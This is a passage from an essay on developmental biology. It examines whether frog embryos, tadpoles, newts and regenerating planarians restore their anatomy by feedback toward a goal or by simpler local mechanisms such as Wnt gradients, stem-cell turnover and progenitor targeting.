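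Zebrafish embryos use a different pair of molecules, Nodal and Lefty. Almuedo-Castillo, Bläßle and colleagues removed 30% of the cells from zebrafish blastulas, and within two hours the proportions of the embryonic layers had adjusted to the smaller size (*Scale-invariant patterning by size-dependent inhibition of Nodal signalling*, 2018). Nodal is a signal that induces the inner layers and makes cells produce its inhibitor, Lefty, which spreads quickly. In a smaller embryo, Lefty reaches a higher concentration and confines Nodal to a smaller region.

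Frogs also seem to have a size signal outside the BMP circuit. Timoshina and Zaraisky describe a comparison of gene activity in normal frog embryos and half-sized ones grown from separated cells. The gene that differed most, which encodes an enzyme called Mmp3, was less than a tenth as active in the small embryos. Mmp3 destroys Tolloid, so a small embryo has more Tolloid and its Chordin does not spread as far. When experimenters blocked Mmp3 in normal-sized embryos, the regions that form the nervous system and the trunk muscles shrank, much as they do in half-sized embryos.

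Nobody knows what makes Mmp3 depend on embryo size. Timoshina and Zaraisky suggest that it responds to a substance that all cells make and that escapes through the embryo's surface. In a sphere of radius $R$, production grows with $R^3$ and escape with $R^2$, so the average concentration is proportional to $R$. This seems a weak signal, because halving the volume reduces the radius, and therefore the concentration, by only about 21%, and Mmp3 would have to drop more than tenfold in response. They also suggest that cells in a small embryo experience more mechanical stress because its surface is more tightly curved.

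### What the frog embryo corrects

The BMP circuit contains feedback that experimenters can trigger with a false signal, so it is more than a steady state that happens to have the right proportions. When Reversade and De Robertis injected Chordin into intact embryos, BMP signalling fell and the embryos made more ADMP, as they would have if they had lost their ventral half. The injection changed the signal without removing any tissue, much as a candle held under a thermostat changes its reading without heating the rest of the room.

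However, the feedback corrects the level of BMP signalling, which determines the anatomy only under certain conditions. A belly piece does not meet those conditions. It has no head, spinal cord or backbone, but its BMP signalling is high throughout, and high signalling sustains itself and keeps ADMP and Chordin switched off. The circuit therefore detects no error, and the belly piece stays as it is.

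Mmp3 does not seem to be part of a feedback loop. Raising BMP signalling doesn't change its level, so Mmp3 would not adjust to a badly proportioned pattern. This is like a heating system that turns up the boiler when an outdoor thermometer registers cold, without measuring room temperature. Engineers call this feedforward control, which can work very well but cannot correct its own errors.

In *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin (2023) contrasts two pictures of development. In one, complex forms emerge from local rules without any correction, as in the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which squares on a grid switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. In the other, cells use feedback to reach particular outcomes. The frog embryo doesn't fit either picture exactly, because its feedback consists of local rules. Each cell adjusts the activity of its genes in response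 to the BMP signal at its own surface.

No single cell can restore the belly. The organiser supplies ADMP, and cells on the other side of the embryo free it and respond to it. But models that include only local responses and moving molecules reproduce the result. *Experimental duplication of bilaterian body axes in spider embryos* describes a simulation of the milkweed bug in which a minimal network of BMP and Sog, the insect version of Chordin, formed opposing gradients. When the modellers split the simulated tissue into a dorsal and a ventral half, the same network re-formed the pattern in both. Mechanical forces can produce similar results. In bird embryos, contraction reinforces itself locally, while the tension it creates suppresses contraction further away. Timoshina and Zaraisky report that this can explain how one or several well-proportioned embryos form after a disturbance. On this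 evidence, explaining why half an embryo forms a whole animal does not require a collective goal about anatomy.

Frog embryos pass the test of range within limits, since they recover from losing half their material as long as the organiser remains. They do less well on the test of new routes, because after the cut the embryo uses the same molecules as before in different amounts. Natural selection has also had plenty of opportunity to favour circuits that work at half the usual volume, since embryos from a single clutch of *Xenopus* eggs can differ by up to 38% in diameter, and so more than twofold in volume.

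### Tadpoles with displaced faces

Tadpoles with misplaced facial organs are a better candidate for reaching normal anatomy by a new route. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin found that in *Xenopus* tadpoles with abnormal faces, misplaced jaws and other structures moved towards their normal positions by paths they do not usually take. Levin writes in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* that these structures stop moving only when the face is correct. In 2019 Kaylinnette Pinet, Kelly McLaughlin and colleagues showed that the correction doesn't depend on thyroid hormone, which drives the later change from tadpole to frog.

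More detailed measurements suggest that Levin's description is too strong. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed embryos to one of two drugs, thioridazine or ivermectin, then returned them to clean water. They compared the tadpoles with untreated ones at stage 45, when tadpoles start to feed, and at stage 49, when the hind limbs are small buds. They measured the eyes and cartilage in 24 to 30 animals per treatment, and the muscles in 15 to 25.

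| Structure | After thioridazine, at stage 49 | After ivermectin, at stage 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye shape | Normal ratio of length to width, but width still abnormal | Abnormal, although normal at stage 45 |
| Angle of the mouth | Normal | Worse than at stage 45 |
| Width of the front of the lower jaw | Improved but still abnormal | Worse in every animal |
| Width of the back of the lower jaw | Improved but still abnormal | Worse |
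| Angle of the ceratohyal, a cartilage in the floor of the mouth | Normal | Worse |
| Area of the orbitohyoideus, a jaw muscle | Normal | Still abnormal |
| Angle of the intermandibularis, a muscle between the jaws | Slightly improved | Worse |

"Normal" here means that the treated group no longer differed significantly from the untreated one. This standard is lenient because a small remaining defect can go undetected in a group of this size. The nerves recovered less well than the face. Nearly all the thioridazine tadpoles had too many nerve branches in the head at stage 45, and only about half looked normal by stage 49. The nerves in their tails became more disorganised.

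At stage 45, the angle of the ceratohyal was abnormal to a similar degree in both groups. It then recovered in the thioridazine tadpoles and got worse in the ivermectin ones, so the size of the defect can't determine whether the tadpole corrects it. Perhaps ivermectin prevents the tissue from detecting the defect or from responding to it. Ivermectin also left the tadpoles with fewer nerves and made them move less. Jones and colleagues suspect that nerves play a part in the correction. Lack of movement might also matter, since muscles pull on the cartilage as it grows.

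The tadpoles pass the test of range for several kinds of disturbance. Earlier studies interfered with dopamine signalling, cartilage formation and a pump that moves hydrogen ions, and the resulting defects could all improve. The organs also travel along unusual paths, though they may rely on existing mechanisms to do so. Tadpoles treated with thioridazine strongly increased the activity of *mmp1*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down collagen, and tadpoles must rebuild their faces anyway when they become frogs.

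Vandenberg and colleagues proposed that each organ measures its position relative to nearby organs. Each organ would then be comparing its position with a set point, but no part of the tadpole would need a plan of the whole face. An experimenter could try to test whether there is such a plan by shifting a group of neighbouring organs together, keeping the distances within the group normal. If each organ responds only to its nearest neighbours, those in the middle of the group should stay where they are, at least at first. If the tissue compares the face with an overall plan, the whole group should move back.

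### Newt tubules with fewer cells

In the 1940s the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which he could produce by chilling or heating newly laid eggs. Their kidney tubules keep their usual form with fewer, larger cells, or even with a single cell bent around the channel. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin takes this as an example of top-down control, in which the anatomical outcome determines which molecular mechanism the cells use.

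The change in the number of cells has a simpler explanation. A newt egg with extra chromosomes is about the same size as any other, so it contains the same amount of material to divide among its cells. If the cells are larger, there must be fewer of them. A tubule that forms from a given volume of tissue will then have fewer cells around it, and this requires no mechanism for counting cells or detecting a wrong number.

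In newts with very large cells, a single kidney cell can bend around the channel to form the tubule, which is a different way of making a tube. Such newts are rare enough that evolution is unlikely to have produced a special response to them. But single cells also wrap around a channel in ordinary animals, for example in the finest blood capillaries and in the smallest airways of insects. Kidney cells might do the same whenever there are too few of them to close the ring, because each cell keeps one face towards the channel and seals its edges against whatever edge it meets, including its own. The tubule therefore passes the test of new routes better than the divided frog embryo does, but it is weak evidence for a collective goal, especially since there is no group of cells around the channel where one cell forms the whole ring.

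## How does a small piece of flatworm rebuild the whole worm?

A divided frog embryo forms a normal animal only if it keeps its organiser, but a piece from almost anywhere in a planarian's body can rebuild the rest. Ivankovic, Haneckova and colleagues report in *Model systems for regeneration* that this takes about two weeks in the laboratory species *Schmidtea mediterranea*. A trunk piece, which has lost both ends, always grows its new head at the end where the old head was.

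### From the cut to the finished worm

First, muscles around the wound contract and pull the skin of the back and belly together. They then relax, which stretches the skin into a thin film over the opening, as Cebrià, Adell and Saló explain in *Rebuilding a planarian*. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* gives 30 to 45 minutes for this step. Within half an hour of the cut, cells near the wound switch on a first set of genes. Any injury has this effect, even one that removes no tissue. More genes follow over the next few hours, including some whose signals help determine where the head and tail will form.

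All the new tissue comes from neoblasts, which are round cells about a hundredth of a millimetre across. They may make up 20–30% of the worm's cells, and they are the only cells that divide, apart from those that produce eggs and sperm. Neoblast division peaks throughout the fragment about six hours after the cut, and even a pinprick can set this off. If tissue is missing, a second peak follows near the wound after two or three days. But *Cellular and Molecular Responses Unique to Major Injury Are Dispensable for Planarian Regeneration* (2019) concludes that worms can regenerate without the responses that occur only after a large injury.

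The new cells gather under the healed skin and form the blastema, which appears after about a day as a thin, pale rim. Most cells inside it have stopped dividing, and it grows because neoblasts in the old tissue, within about half a millimetre of the wound, keep adding cells at its base. By the third day, small clusters of muscle cells, called the head pole and the tail pole, have collected at the tips of the two blastemas. They help organise the tissue around them. Cells transplanted from the tip of a head can start a new head elsewhere.

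The fragment often cannot eat until it has finished regenerating, so it can't just add a full-sized head and tail. If a 3 mm trunk piece is cut from a 9 mm worm, the finished worm can contain no more material than the piece did, and organs that suited the larger worm have to shrink or move. The piece forms new tissue until about day five and spends roughly another nine days reshaping what it already had. Cell death peaks near the wound at four hours and throughout the body at three days. Many surviving cells also digest some of their own contents.

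### What a single neoblast can do

A strong dose of radiation kills every neoblast. The worm can then no longer regenerate or replace the cells it loses through normal wear, and it dies within weeks. In 2011, researchers irradiated worms from a strain that reproduces sexually and injected each one with a single cell from a strain that reproduces by tearing itself in two. Of the 130 injected worms, seven recovered and regrew the parts they had lost. All 78 irradiated worms in a comparison group died. The success rate was low partly because many injections failed to deliver a neoblast. Only 20 of 60 worms checked immediately afterwards contained one.

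The researchers repeatedly cut up three of the survivors to establish lasting lines. The DNA of these worms matched the donor strain at every site tested, and like that strain, the worms reproduced by tearing themselves in two. Ivankovic and colleagues regard the experiment as conclusive evidence that some neoblasts can give rise to every type of cell in the adult. *Prospectively Isolated Tetraspanin+ Neoblasts Are Adult Pluripotent Stem Cells Underlying Planaria Regeneration* reports that single neoblasts, selected by a protein on the cell surface, rescued more worms.

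The descendants of one cell had therefore replaced the host's body, and the worm still had its head, trunk and tail in the right places. This layout probably did not come from the injected cell. Neoblasts in the tail are as versatile as those elsewhere but don't make eye cells, so something in the surrounding tissue must limit what they make.

### Positional information in the muscle

*Muscle Cells Provide Instructions for Planarian Regeneration* (Witchley, Mayer and colleagues, 2013) traced this information to muscle. The team studied more than 20 position control genes, which are active in particular regions of the body and either affect its layout or probably regulate signals that do. Researchers can test the effect of such a gene by silencing it with RNA interference, a method that makes cells destroy the RNA copied from the gene.

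All of these genes were active in muscle just under the skin. When Witchley and colleagues stained worms for 19 of them at once, at least 95% of the muscle cells in each of seven regions showed a signal. The combination of active genes differs between head and tail, between back and belly, and between the midline and the edges, so it can serve as a set of coordinates.

In one experiment, researchers transplanted plugs of tissue from the front of irradiated worms, which had no neoblasts left, into the rear of healthy ones. The hosts developed outgrowths with a head-end gene active at the tip and a tail-end gene active at the base. Specialised cells in the plug must have carried some record of where they came from, even though the host's neoblasts supplied the new tissue.

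A second experiment showed that muscle cells can change their coordinates. Witchley and colleagues irradiated worms and then cut off their tails, so that the tail pieces could not make new cells. The existing muscle at the front of these pieces switched on *wnt2*, a gene normally active in the head. The activity of another gene, *wntP-2*, which normally forms a broad gradient from the tail tip, shrank back towards the tip. Both genes were active in 46% of muscle cells at the front after two days and 66% after four, as expected if the same cells were switching coordinates.

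These pieces had begun to acquire the muscle pattern of a short whole worm while they still had the anatomy of a tail. A set point would also have to be able to differ from the present anatomy. But the experiment shows only that the pattern changed, not that anything measured the difference between the muscle pattern and the rest of the body.

The muscle pattern affects what neoblasts make. When Witchley and colleagues silenced *wnt1*, a gene that muscle cells switch on at wounds, precursors of eye cells appeared at wounds that would normally have produced tails. They could not tell whether the gene's protein acts on neoblasts directly.

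### How each end becomes a head or a tail

The gene *wnt1* encodes one of a family of signalling proteins called Wnts. In the main Wnt pathway, a cell that receives the signal stops breaking down a protein called beta-catenin, which then builds up and switches on certain genes.

In *Antagonistic Self-Organizing Patterning Systems Control Maintenance and Regeneration of the Anteroposterior Axis*, Stückemann, Cleland and colleagues (2017) cut worms into ten slices from head to tail and measured the beta-catenin in each. The tail tip contained about four times as much as the head. The RNA for beta-catenin did not follow this gradient, so the difference arises after cells have copied the gene into RNA.

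High beta-catenin leads to a tail and low beta-catenin to a head. If researchers silence the beta-catenin gene, a trunk fragment grows a head at each end. If they silence *APC*, whose protein helps break down beta-catenin, the fragment grows two tails.

A trunk fragment normally grows a head at its front end and a tail at its back end. Muscle cells switch on *wnt1* at both wounds, which favours a tail. At the forward-facing wound they also switch on *notum* within about three hours, and its protein blocks Wnt signals. Silencing *notum* produces a tail where the head should be, and silencing *wnt1* produces a head where the tail should be.

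This early response doesn't depend on neoblasts for either gene. It is still unclear how the muscle cells distinguish a forward-facing wound from a backward-facing one, although muscle fibres run in fixed directions through the body wall and might provide a cue. If cells at the cut can detect which way it faces, they can start a head at the front without detecting that the old one is missing. But direction can't be the only cue, because a nick in the side of a worm also has a forward-facing edge and heals without growing a head.

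The difference between head and tail wounds takes longer to appear. Stückemann and colleagues compared wounds that would produce a head, wounds that would produce a tail, and cuts in the side that would only heal. They found no consistent difference in beta-catenin for the first 12 hours. At about 16 hours, it began to rise at tail-forming wounds and fall at head-forming ones. They don't know why *wnt1* has no measurable effect on beta-catenin before then. Cells may not yet have made the *wnt1* protein, or its effect may be too small for the researchers' method to detect.

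Biologists also disagree about whether the poles help determine if a blastema becomes a head or a tail. Without a gene called *pbx*, no poles form and the blastemas stay small. Ivankovic and colleagues report that such blastemas become neither head nor tail. Cebrià and colleagues interpret the same experiments as showing that the fragment keeps the correct polarity, so polarity must be set first and the poles must help carry it out. The change at 16 hours fits Cebrià and colleagues' view better, because the poles are not complete until later.

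### A gradient that renews itself

A gradient usually needs a source, and the trunk fragment has lost the tail tip. Stückemann and colleagues found that Wnt signalling helps to create its own source by making cells produce more Wnt. When they silenced *evi*, a gene that cells need in order to release Wnt proteins, several Wnt genes became less active. When they increased signalling by silencing *APC*, the same genes became more active along most of the body.

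Unchecked, such positive feedback would spread through the whole worm. A possible restraint is *notum*, which is active in the head and, at a low level, in the tail, where Wnt signalling also switches it on. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that chemicals that react and diffuse can form a pattern from a nearly uniform start. In the version Stückemann and colleagues have in mind, an activator promotes the production of both itself and an inhibitor, which usually has to spread further than the activator. A small local excess of activator grows into a peak, while the inhibitor prevents other peaks nearby. If someone cuts the peak away, the remaining tissue can form another.

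Stückemann and colleagues also tested whether the tail gradient depends on the head. They silenced the gene *ptc*, which made trunk fragments grow two tails and no head. Beta-catenin was high at both ends and low in the middle, so a tail can form its gradient without a head.

The head seems to have its own system. When beta-catenin is low throughout the worm, several small heads sprout around its edge, each with its own midline and a roughly normal arrangement of gene activity. If low beta-catenin alone turned cells into head tissue, the whole body should become head tissue instead. In an ordinary worm, the head and tail systems inhibit each other. Weakening the tail's Wnt signals made some head genes up to twice as active and extended their activity towards the rear.

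The full model adds an outside trigger to these loops. Wnt signalling does not switch on *wnt1* as it does the other Wnt genes of the tail, and may even suppress it. Stückemann and colleagues therefore doubt that a self-contained Turing system rebuilds the gradient. They propose that *wnt1* and *notum* start the process at the wound and the feedback loops then continue it.

Their model does not yet explain why the new worm has the right proportions. In head pieces that regrew tails and tail pieces that regrew heads, the gradient recovered its normal shape within 14 days, but over a much shorter body. Divided embryos face the same scaling problem, but it is more severe in planarians. *S. mediterranea* ranges from 0.5 to 20 mm long, growing when fed and shrinking when starved. If a gradient depended only on diffusion and breakdown, a 40-fold change in its reach would require a 1,600-fold change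 in the rate of breakdown, assuming diffusion stayed the same. Ivankovic and colleagues doubt that free diffusion could carry signals over centimetres and describe scaling as unsolved.

### Triggers and feedback

Several steps seem to start once and continue without any check on the result. The injury sets off wound closure, the earliest gene activity and the first peak of cell division. The burst of *notum* at a forward-facing wound also looks like a trigger, since it begins long before there is a new head to measure.

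The positive feedback in the Wnt loop has the opposite effect to a thermostat, enlarging a small difference in signalling until one end of the fragment is firmly committed to becoming a tail. Mutual inhibition between head and tail has a similar effect, because weakening one side strengthens the other. Both mechanisms are good at establishing a difference between the two ends and maintaining it.

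Negative feedback probably comes from inhibitors such as *notum* in the tail. If Wnt signalling rises too far, the cells make more inhibitor and the signal falls. As in the frog's BMP circuit, the feedback corrects the level of a signal. None of these experiments shows that the loop measures the size of the head or the position of the pharynx, the muscular tube the worm feeds through.

The anatomy can still come to match the signals because planarians continually replace their specialised cells. As old cells in the trunk fragment die, neoblasts replace them with cells that suit the new coordinates. This could work without any check on the anatomy, just as a city that replaces every street lamp on a fixed schedule will have mostly working lamps even if nobody checks which ones have failed. Control could then be closed-loop for the signals and open-loop for the anatomy. This explanation would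 be too simple if the rate of replacement depended on how much of an organ was missing.

### Where regeneration fails

A planarian's pharynx and the tip of its head in front of the eyes both lack neoblasts, and neither survives on its own if cut off. The rest of the worm can replace both.

Popular accounts often say that a planarian can regenerate from 1/279 of its body. The number comes from Thomas Hunt Morgan. The Node's *Forgotten classics* (2016) describes his 1898 paper on *Planaria maculata*, in which he asked how small a fragment could be and still regenerate. According to Ivankovic and colleagues, Morgan reported regeneration in a piece that he estimated to be 1/279 of the donor. Exploratorium's *Planaria* instead describes him cutting a worm into as many as 279 pieces. That is a different result, and it is unlikely that every piece would regenerate, because pieces from the tip of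 the head or the pharynx do not.

A fraction is also a poor measure of the limit because worms vary so much in size. Later researchers put the smallest piece that can regenerate at under 10,000 cells. A large *S. mediterranea* has about eight million cells, so such a piece is less than 1/800 of the worm, but the smallest whole worms of this species also have fewer than 10,000 cells. Perhaps very small pieces fail because a worm of that size can barely exist.

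Holmes (1911), in *Minimal size reduction in planarians through successive regenerations*, cut a worm into 15 or 20 pieces, let them regenerate, then cut the resulting small worms again and repeated the process. The tiny pieces this produced had less wounded surface than pieces of the same size cut directly from a large worm. Near the minimum size for regeneration, regrowth became very slow, and many pieces lived for months without replacing what they had lost. If tissue can detect that something is missing even when it cannot replace it, these pieces would be a good place to look for the signal.

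Some other planarian species regenerate much less well. *Dendrocoelum lacteum* cannot regrow a head from the rear half of its body, and the marine species *Bdelloura candida* seems to barely regenerate. In 2013, researchers restored head regrowth in rear pieces of *D. lacteum* by silencing beta-catenin. The cells were able to build a head, but too much Wnt signalling had kept them from starting. So losing the head, a large departure from the normal form, was not enough to make these pieces grow a new one.

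Even the best regenerators can end up with the wrong anatomy. Blocking gap junctions can give a worm two heads, and so can cutting it. Ivankovic and colleagues cite work by Randolph from 1897 in which worms split from the front often grew two heads, and worms split from the rear often grew two tails. This is probably because each half of a split head has a cut edge like that of a worm sliced down the middle, so it replaces its missing side and becomes a whole head. Cells that respond to the tissue beside the cut would produce both heads. If they responded to the number of heads on the whole worm, they should have stopped at least one from forming.

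## Do regenerating worms detect what is missing or misplaced?

If a planarian corrects its anatomy by comparing it with a set point, a missing organ should produce a large error signal. Experimenters can test this by removing the eyes or the pharynx completely while leaving almost everything else in place. Cutting off the head is a worse test because it removes many organs at once, leaves a big wound and shifts the expression of the position control genes. If something in the worm detects that the eyes or pharynx are missing, neoblasts should respond by making more cells for that organ in particular.

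### How an eye can grow back undetected

Neoblasts in roughly the front third of the worm produce eye progenitors, cells committed to becoming part of an eye, which migrate to the eye and mature there. LoCascio, Reddien and Lapan (2017), in *Eye Absence Does Not Regulate Planarian Stem Cells during Eye Regeneration*, found that neoblasts make more of these progenitors after decapitation. Removing only an eye did not increase production, although the eye still grew back. Large head wounds that left both eyes intact did increase it. So the loss of an eye is neither sufficient nor necessary for neoblasts to make more eye progenitors.

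An eye can regrow under these conditions because planarians replace their eye cells all the time. Suppose that $p$ new cells join an eye each day and that a fraction $d$ of its cells die each day. The number of cells $N$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = p - dN$$

and stops changing when $N = p/d$. With $p = 10$ and $d = 0.1$, the eye settles at 100 cells. An eye of 40 cells gains ten a day and loses four, so it grows. An eye of 150 gains ten and loses 15, so it shrinks. An eye that starts from nothing has about 50 cells after a week, 75 after two weeks and 90 after 23 days.

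The eye therefore returns to the same size whatever size it starts from, but no part of the worm needs to measure it or store the number 100. Similarly, water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out settles at the depth where it drains as fast as it arrives. This can be called negative feedback, since a larger eye loses more cells, but the process involves no separate measurement of eye size that an experimenter could distort.

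The real eye may be slightly more complicated than the equation. LoCascio and colleagues found less cell death in a regrowing eye than in an established one. The equation already predicts fewer deaths in a small eye, because it has fewer cells to lose. But *Mechanisms of tissue-specific regeneration in planarians* (LoCascio, 2017), a doctoral thesis, describes a lower *rate* of death. If each cell is less likely to die, the eye will regrow faster than the equation predicts. With no deaths at all, it would reach 100 cells in ten days. The rate might be lower because every cell in a new eye is young. Or cells might survive better because the eye is small, which would be a response to its size. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the death rates of young cells in regrowing and full-sized eyes.

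### The dispute over the pharynx

Bohr, Shiroor and Adler (2021) came to a different conclusion about the pharynx in *Planarian stem cells sense the identity of the missing pharynx*. They briefly soaked worms in sodium azide, which makes them push the pharynx out, and then plucked it off without wounding the body wall. Three days later, they counted the stem cells with active *FoxA*, a gene the worm needs to regrow the organ, just in front of where the pharynx had been.

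The number of these cells rose after the worm lost its pharynx, but not after it lost its head. Removing 50–80% of the pharynx also raised the number, but slitting the pharynx without removing tissue did not. Progenitors for the eyes, muscle, nervous system and excretory system increased after the worm lost its head, but not after it lost its pharynx.

Bohr and colleagues also removed the head or pharynx from worms, gave them a chemical label that cells take up when they copy their DNA, and counted the labelled cells in the pharynx a week after surgery. When they applied the label immediately after surgery, losing either part increased the number of labelled cells. When they applied it a day later, only losing the pharynx did. Regrowth of the pharynx also depended most on cell division during the second day after surgery. Worms normally eat again about a week after losing the pharynx, but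 when a drug blocked division during that second day, only half could eat by day 20, and the last recovered on day 32.

The same drug did not stop a removed eye from growing back, even when the worms spent two days in it. Bohr and colleagues therefore agree with LoCascio and colleagues about the eye. The review *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* still takes the older view, attributing eye regrowth in planarians to neoblasts that "sense missing tissue identity".

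In *Planarian progenitor responses to injury are not specific to missing tissue identity*, Pellegrini and Reddien (2026) tested whether an uninjured organ also gains extra cells after a wound nearby. They cut pieces from the sides of worms, made incisions that removed no tissue, or cut off the tip of the head. Two days later, when cell division near a large wound peaks, they labelled dividing cells for 16 hours. All three kinds of wound increased the number of new cells that entered the uninjured brain.

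To test whether damaged nerve fibres had signalled an injury to the brain, Pellegrini and Reddien cut between the brain's two lobes, which severs many fibres. This did not significantly increase the number of new brain cells. Cutting a nerve cord did not significantly increase the number of new neurons in the cord either, but removing the pharynx did, even though that leaves the cords intact. The extra cells appeared where a wound had made neoblasts divide more, whether or not the wound had damaged the tissue that the new cells joined.

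The uninjured pharynx responded in the same way. A wound beside it increased the number of new pharynx neurons (at least 34 worms per group) and new pharynx muscle cells (at least 21 per group). Cutting a wedge from the head increased neither. Pellegrini and Reddien call the extra cell production in uninjured tissue a bystander effect. Some cell types did not show it, including two kinds of neuron in the middle of the brain.

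In Pellegrini and Reddien's explanation, the worm constantly replaces its cells, positional information determines which progenitors form in each region, and wounds speed up cell division nearby. The regions are wider than the organs they supply, so a wound increases production of roughly the right cells along with some that the worm doesn't need. They argue that this system is much simpler than a separate detector for each of the more than 125 cell types in an adult planarian.

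Other tissues fit the explanation to different degrees. After a wound to the side of the worm, new peripheral neurons joined the intact tissue near the wound about as readily as they joined the blastema. New muscle cells were better targeted, with more appearing at the wound and fewer in distant parts of the body. The first skin over a blastema came from cells that had stopped dividing before the injury. Extra skin cells produced in response to the wound did not appear until 16 to 22 days afterwards, and they also joined uninjured skin.

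The two pharynx studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Bohr and colleagues | Pellegrini and Reddien |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the worms | 2–3 mm | 3–5 mm |
| Labelling of dividing cells | For 4 hours, immediately or one day after injury | Usually for 16 hours, starting two days after injury |
| Pharynx progenitors after a wound beside the pharynx | No increase at 3 days in stem cells with *FoxA* active | Increase at 2 and 3 days in progenitors that had stopped dividing, gone by day 6 |
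| New neurons after chemical removal of the pharynx | No increase in the brain | Increase in the nerve cords |

The results conflict most directly on the wound beside the pharynx. Different markers may explain this, because counting *FoxA* stem cells can miss some of the new cells entering the pharynx. In Bohr and colleagues' experiments, losing the head sent extra new cells into the pharynx without increasing the number of *FoxA* stem cells. Their labelling was also shorter and ended before cell division near the wound peaked, so it was less likely to detect a modest bystander effect.

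Decapitation is a questionable comparison too. Pellegrini and Reddien point out that trunk tissue at the wound takes on head identity, so neoblasts there receive signals to make head cells. That change, rather than the worm still having its pharynx, might explain a lack of extra pharynx progenitors.

But a general burst of division doesn't easily explain why losing the pharynx increased the number of dividing pharynx progenitors without increasing the number of dividing muscle or nerve progenitors in the same area. Pellegrini and Reddien accept that a specific signal could add to the general response and suggest that one might have evolved for the pharynx because it is exposed and often injured. Bohr and colleagues also cite evidence that excretory progenitors divide more when researchers deplete the excretory tissue.

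There is now little doubt about the bystander effect, since Bohr and colleagues saw something similar when they labelled cells immediately. Researchers still disagree about whether losing the pharynx provides an additional, specific boost. Counting both kinds of progenitor in the same worms, after both kinds of wound, would do much to settle this.

If the boost is real, the next step is to find the signal. Bohr and colleagues raise the possibility that an intact organ gives off an inhibitor, which disappears when the organ does. Experimenters could then block the inhibitor in a worm with a complete pharynx and supply it to a worm without one. If the first worm made extra pharynx progenitors and the second did not, that would be good evidence of an error signal, though one about the amount of pharynx rather than the layout of the worm.

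### Eyes in the wrong place

An organ can also be present but misplaced. In *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance*, Hill and Petersen (2018) created this situation by silencing *notum*, which shifts the pattern of the head forwards. Of 143 uninjured worms, 129 grew a second pair of eyes in front of the first. Both pairs worked, since worms with either pair alone still moved away from light.

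Hill and Petersen cut out eyes from both pairs. All 40 of the new front eyes grew back, but only 1 of the 38 old eyes did. Yet old eyes that were left in place lasted for the full 200 days of the experiment, more than three times as long as a planarian takes to replace all the cells in an eye. New cells were still joining the old eyes, and both pairs disappeared when the researchers silenced *ovo*, a gene that progenitors need to become eye cells.

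The old eyes did not regrow, even though eye progenitors were nearby and the usual wound genes became active. Removing neighbouring tissue, which makes neoblasts produce more eye progenitors, did not make them regrow either, so a lack of progenitors was not the cause. It seems that an eye can start only in a particular place, but an existing eye can maintain itself elsewhere by capturing progenitors that come near it.

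Eyes also compete for these progenitors. The four-eyed worms had about as many eye cells in total as ordinary worms, but fewer in each eye. When Hill and Petersen removed an old eye, the front eye on the same side became larger than the one on the other side within 16 days, although the number of eye progenitors did not rise. The surviving eye received a larger $p$ and so settled at a larger $p/d$. This requires no signal that an eye is missing, though an observer might take it for compensation.

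Silencing a different pair of genes, *wnt11-6* and *fzd5/8-4*, shifted the pattern the other way. New eyes formed behind the old ones. When eyes were removed, seven of ten new eyes grew back, compared with none of 11 old eyes.

A similar mismatch arises during normal regeneration. When Hill and Petersen cut off about 80% of a worm, the eyes in the remaining head piece were too far back for the shorter body. If the researchers removed an eye two or four days later, a new one grew further forward, at the correct position relative to the brain, whereas an eye they only damaged recovered where it was. Uninjured eyes also reached the correct position, but over several weeks.

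Planarians can therefore correct the position of some misplaced eyes. Hill and Petersen suggest that this happens as the old eye slowly replaces its cells while the body is remodelled around it. The process can fail when the mismatch is large. Of 20 pieces cut from very near the front of the head, three grew an extra pair of eyes.

### Three rules for placing an eye

Atabay, LoCascio and colleagues (2018), in *Self-organization and progenitor targeting generate stable patterns in planarian regeneration*, used surgery alone to produce genetically normal worms with several working extra eyes. This avoids a problem with silencing *notum*, which interferes with the worm's patterning system and so might also damage whatever would normally correct the extra eyes. Atabay's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms of self-organization in planarian regeneration*, reports that worms with three, four or five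 eyes kept them for the rest of their lives.

Three rules account for these worms. First, eye progenitors form across a much larger region than the eyes occupy (broad specification). Second, they migrate towards a target zone, a small area on each side of the head whose position depends on signals outside the progenitors. Third, an existing eye attracts or captures progenitors and adds them to its structure, even outside the target zone (self-organisation).

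In an undisturbed worm, the eyes sit in the target zones, so the last two rules lead progenitors to the same place. After a cut, the target zone may move while an old eye stays behind. Some progenitors then join the old eye, and others may start a new one in the target zone. Once both eyes exist, incoming progenitors can maintain each of them. Peter Reddien, whose laboratory did this work, told MIT News that self-organisation and external cues are competing forces that together determine the outcome.

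The rules also predict what happens to a transplanted eye. *map3k1 is required for spatial restriction of progenitor differentiation in planarians* (Canales, King and Reddien, 2026) explains that an eye moved outside its target zone persists if progenitors can still reach it. If someone then removes the eye, it does not grow back there, because new progenitors go to the original target zone.

A progenitor must also not mature while it is still migrating. Canales and colleagues found that the gene *map3k1* restrains this maturation. After four weeks of silencing the gene, 156 of 200 worms had more than one extra eye, and single eye cells appeared as far back as the tail. Some were there after only one week. These eyes and cells were scattered, unlike the neat extra pairs that form when *notum* is silenced.

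The position control genes stayed largely normal. When Canales and colleagues removed every visible eye, new eyes formed in the usual target zones and none of the misplaced ones returned. They also labelled dividing cells in silenced worms and grafted tissue from those worms into normal ones. In 13 of 20 hosts, labelled cells left the graft and became eye cells in the wrong places. Because the hosts had normal positional signals, the fault must lie at least partly in the migrating cells. *map3k1 suppresses terminal differentiation of migratory eye progenitors in planarian regeneration*, an independent study, also found that the gene holds these cells back from maturing.

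The results for the pharynx are harder to interpret. When researchers removed it from a silenced worm, it regrew in its usual place, though it was sometimes disorganised. In tail pieces, which had to build a pharynx from scratch, it formed too far forward.

The mistakes accumulated. After eight weeks, pharynx muscle cells had matured inside the brain, and within 12 weeks all the worms had developed teratomas, which are growths of jumbled tissue. A misplaced cell can attract others of its kind, so captured progenitors may make these growths larger. Intact positional signals and normal surrounding tissue were not enough to correct the errors. This doesn't rule out a separate correction system, because *map3k1* might be part of it, but it does show how much the worm's anatomy depends on individual cells maturing only when they receive the right local signal.

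### Can a goal allow extra eyes?

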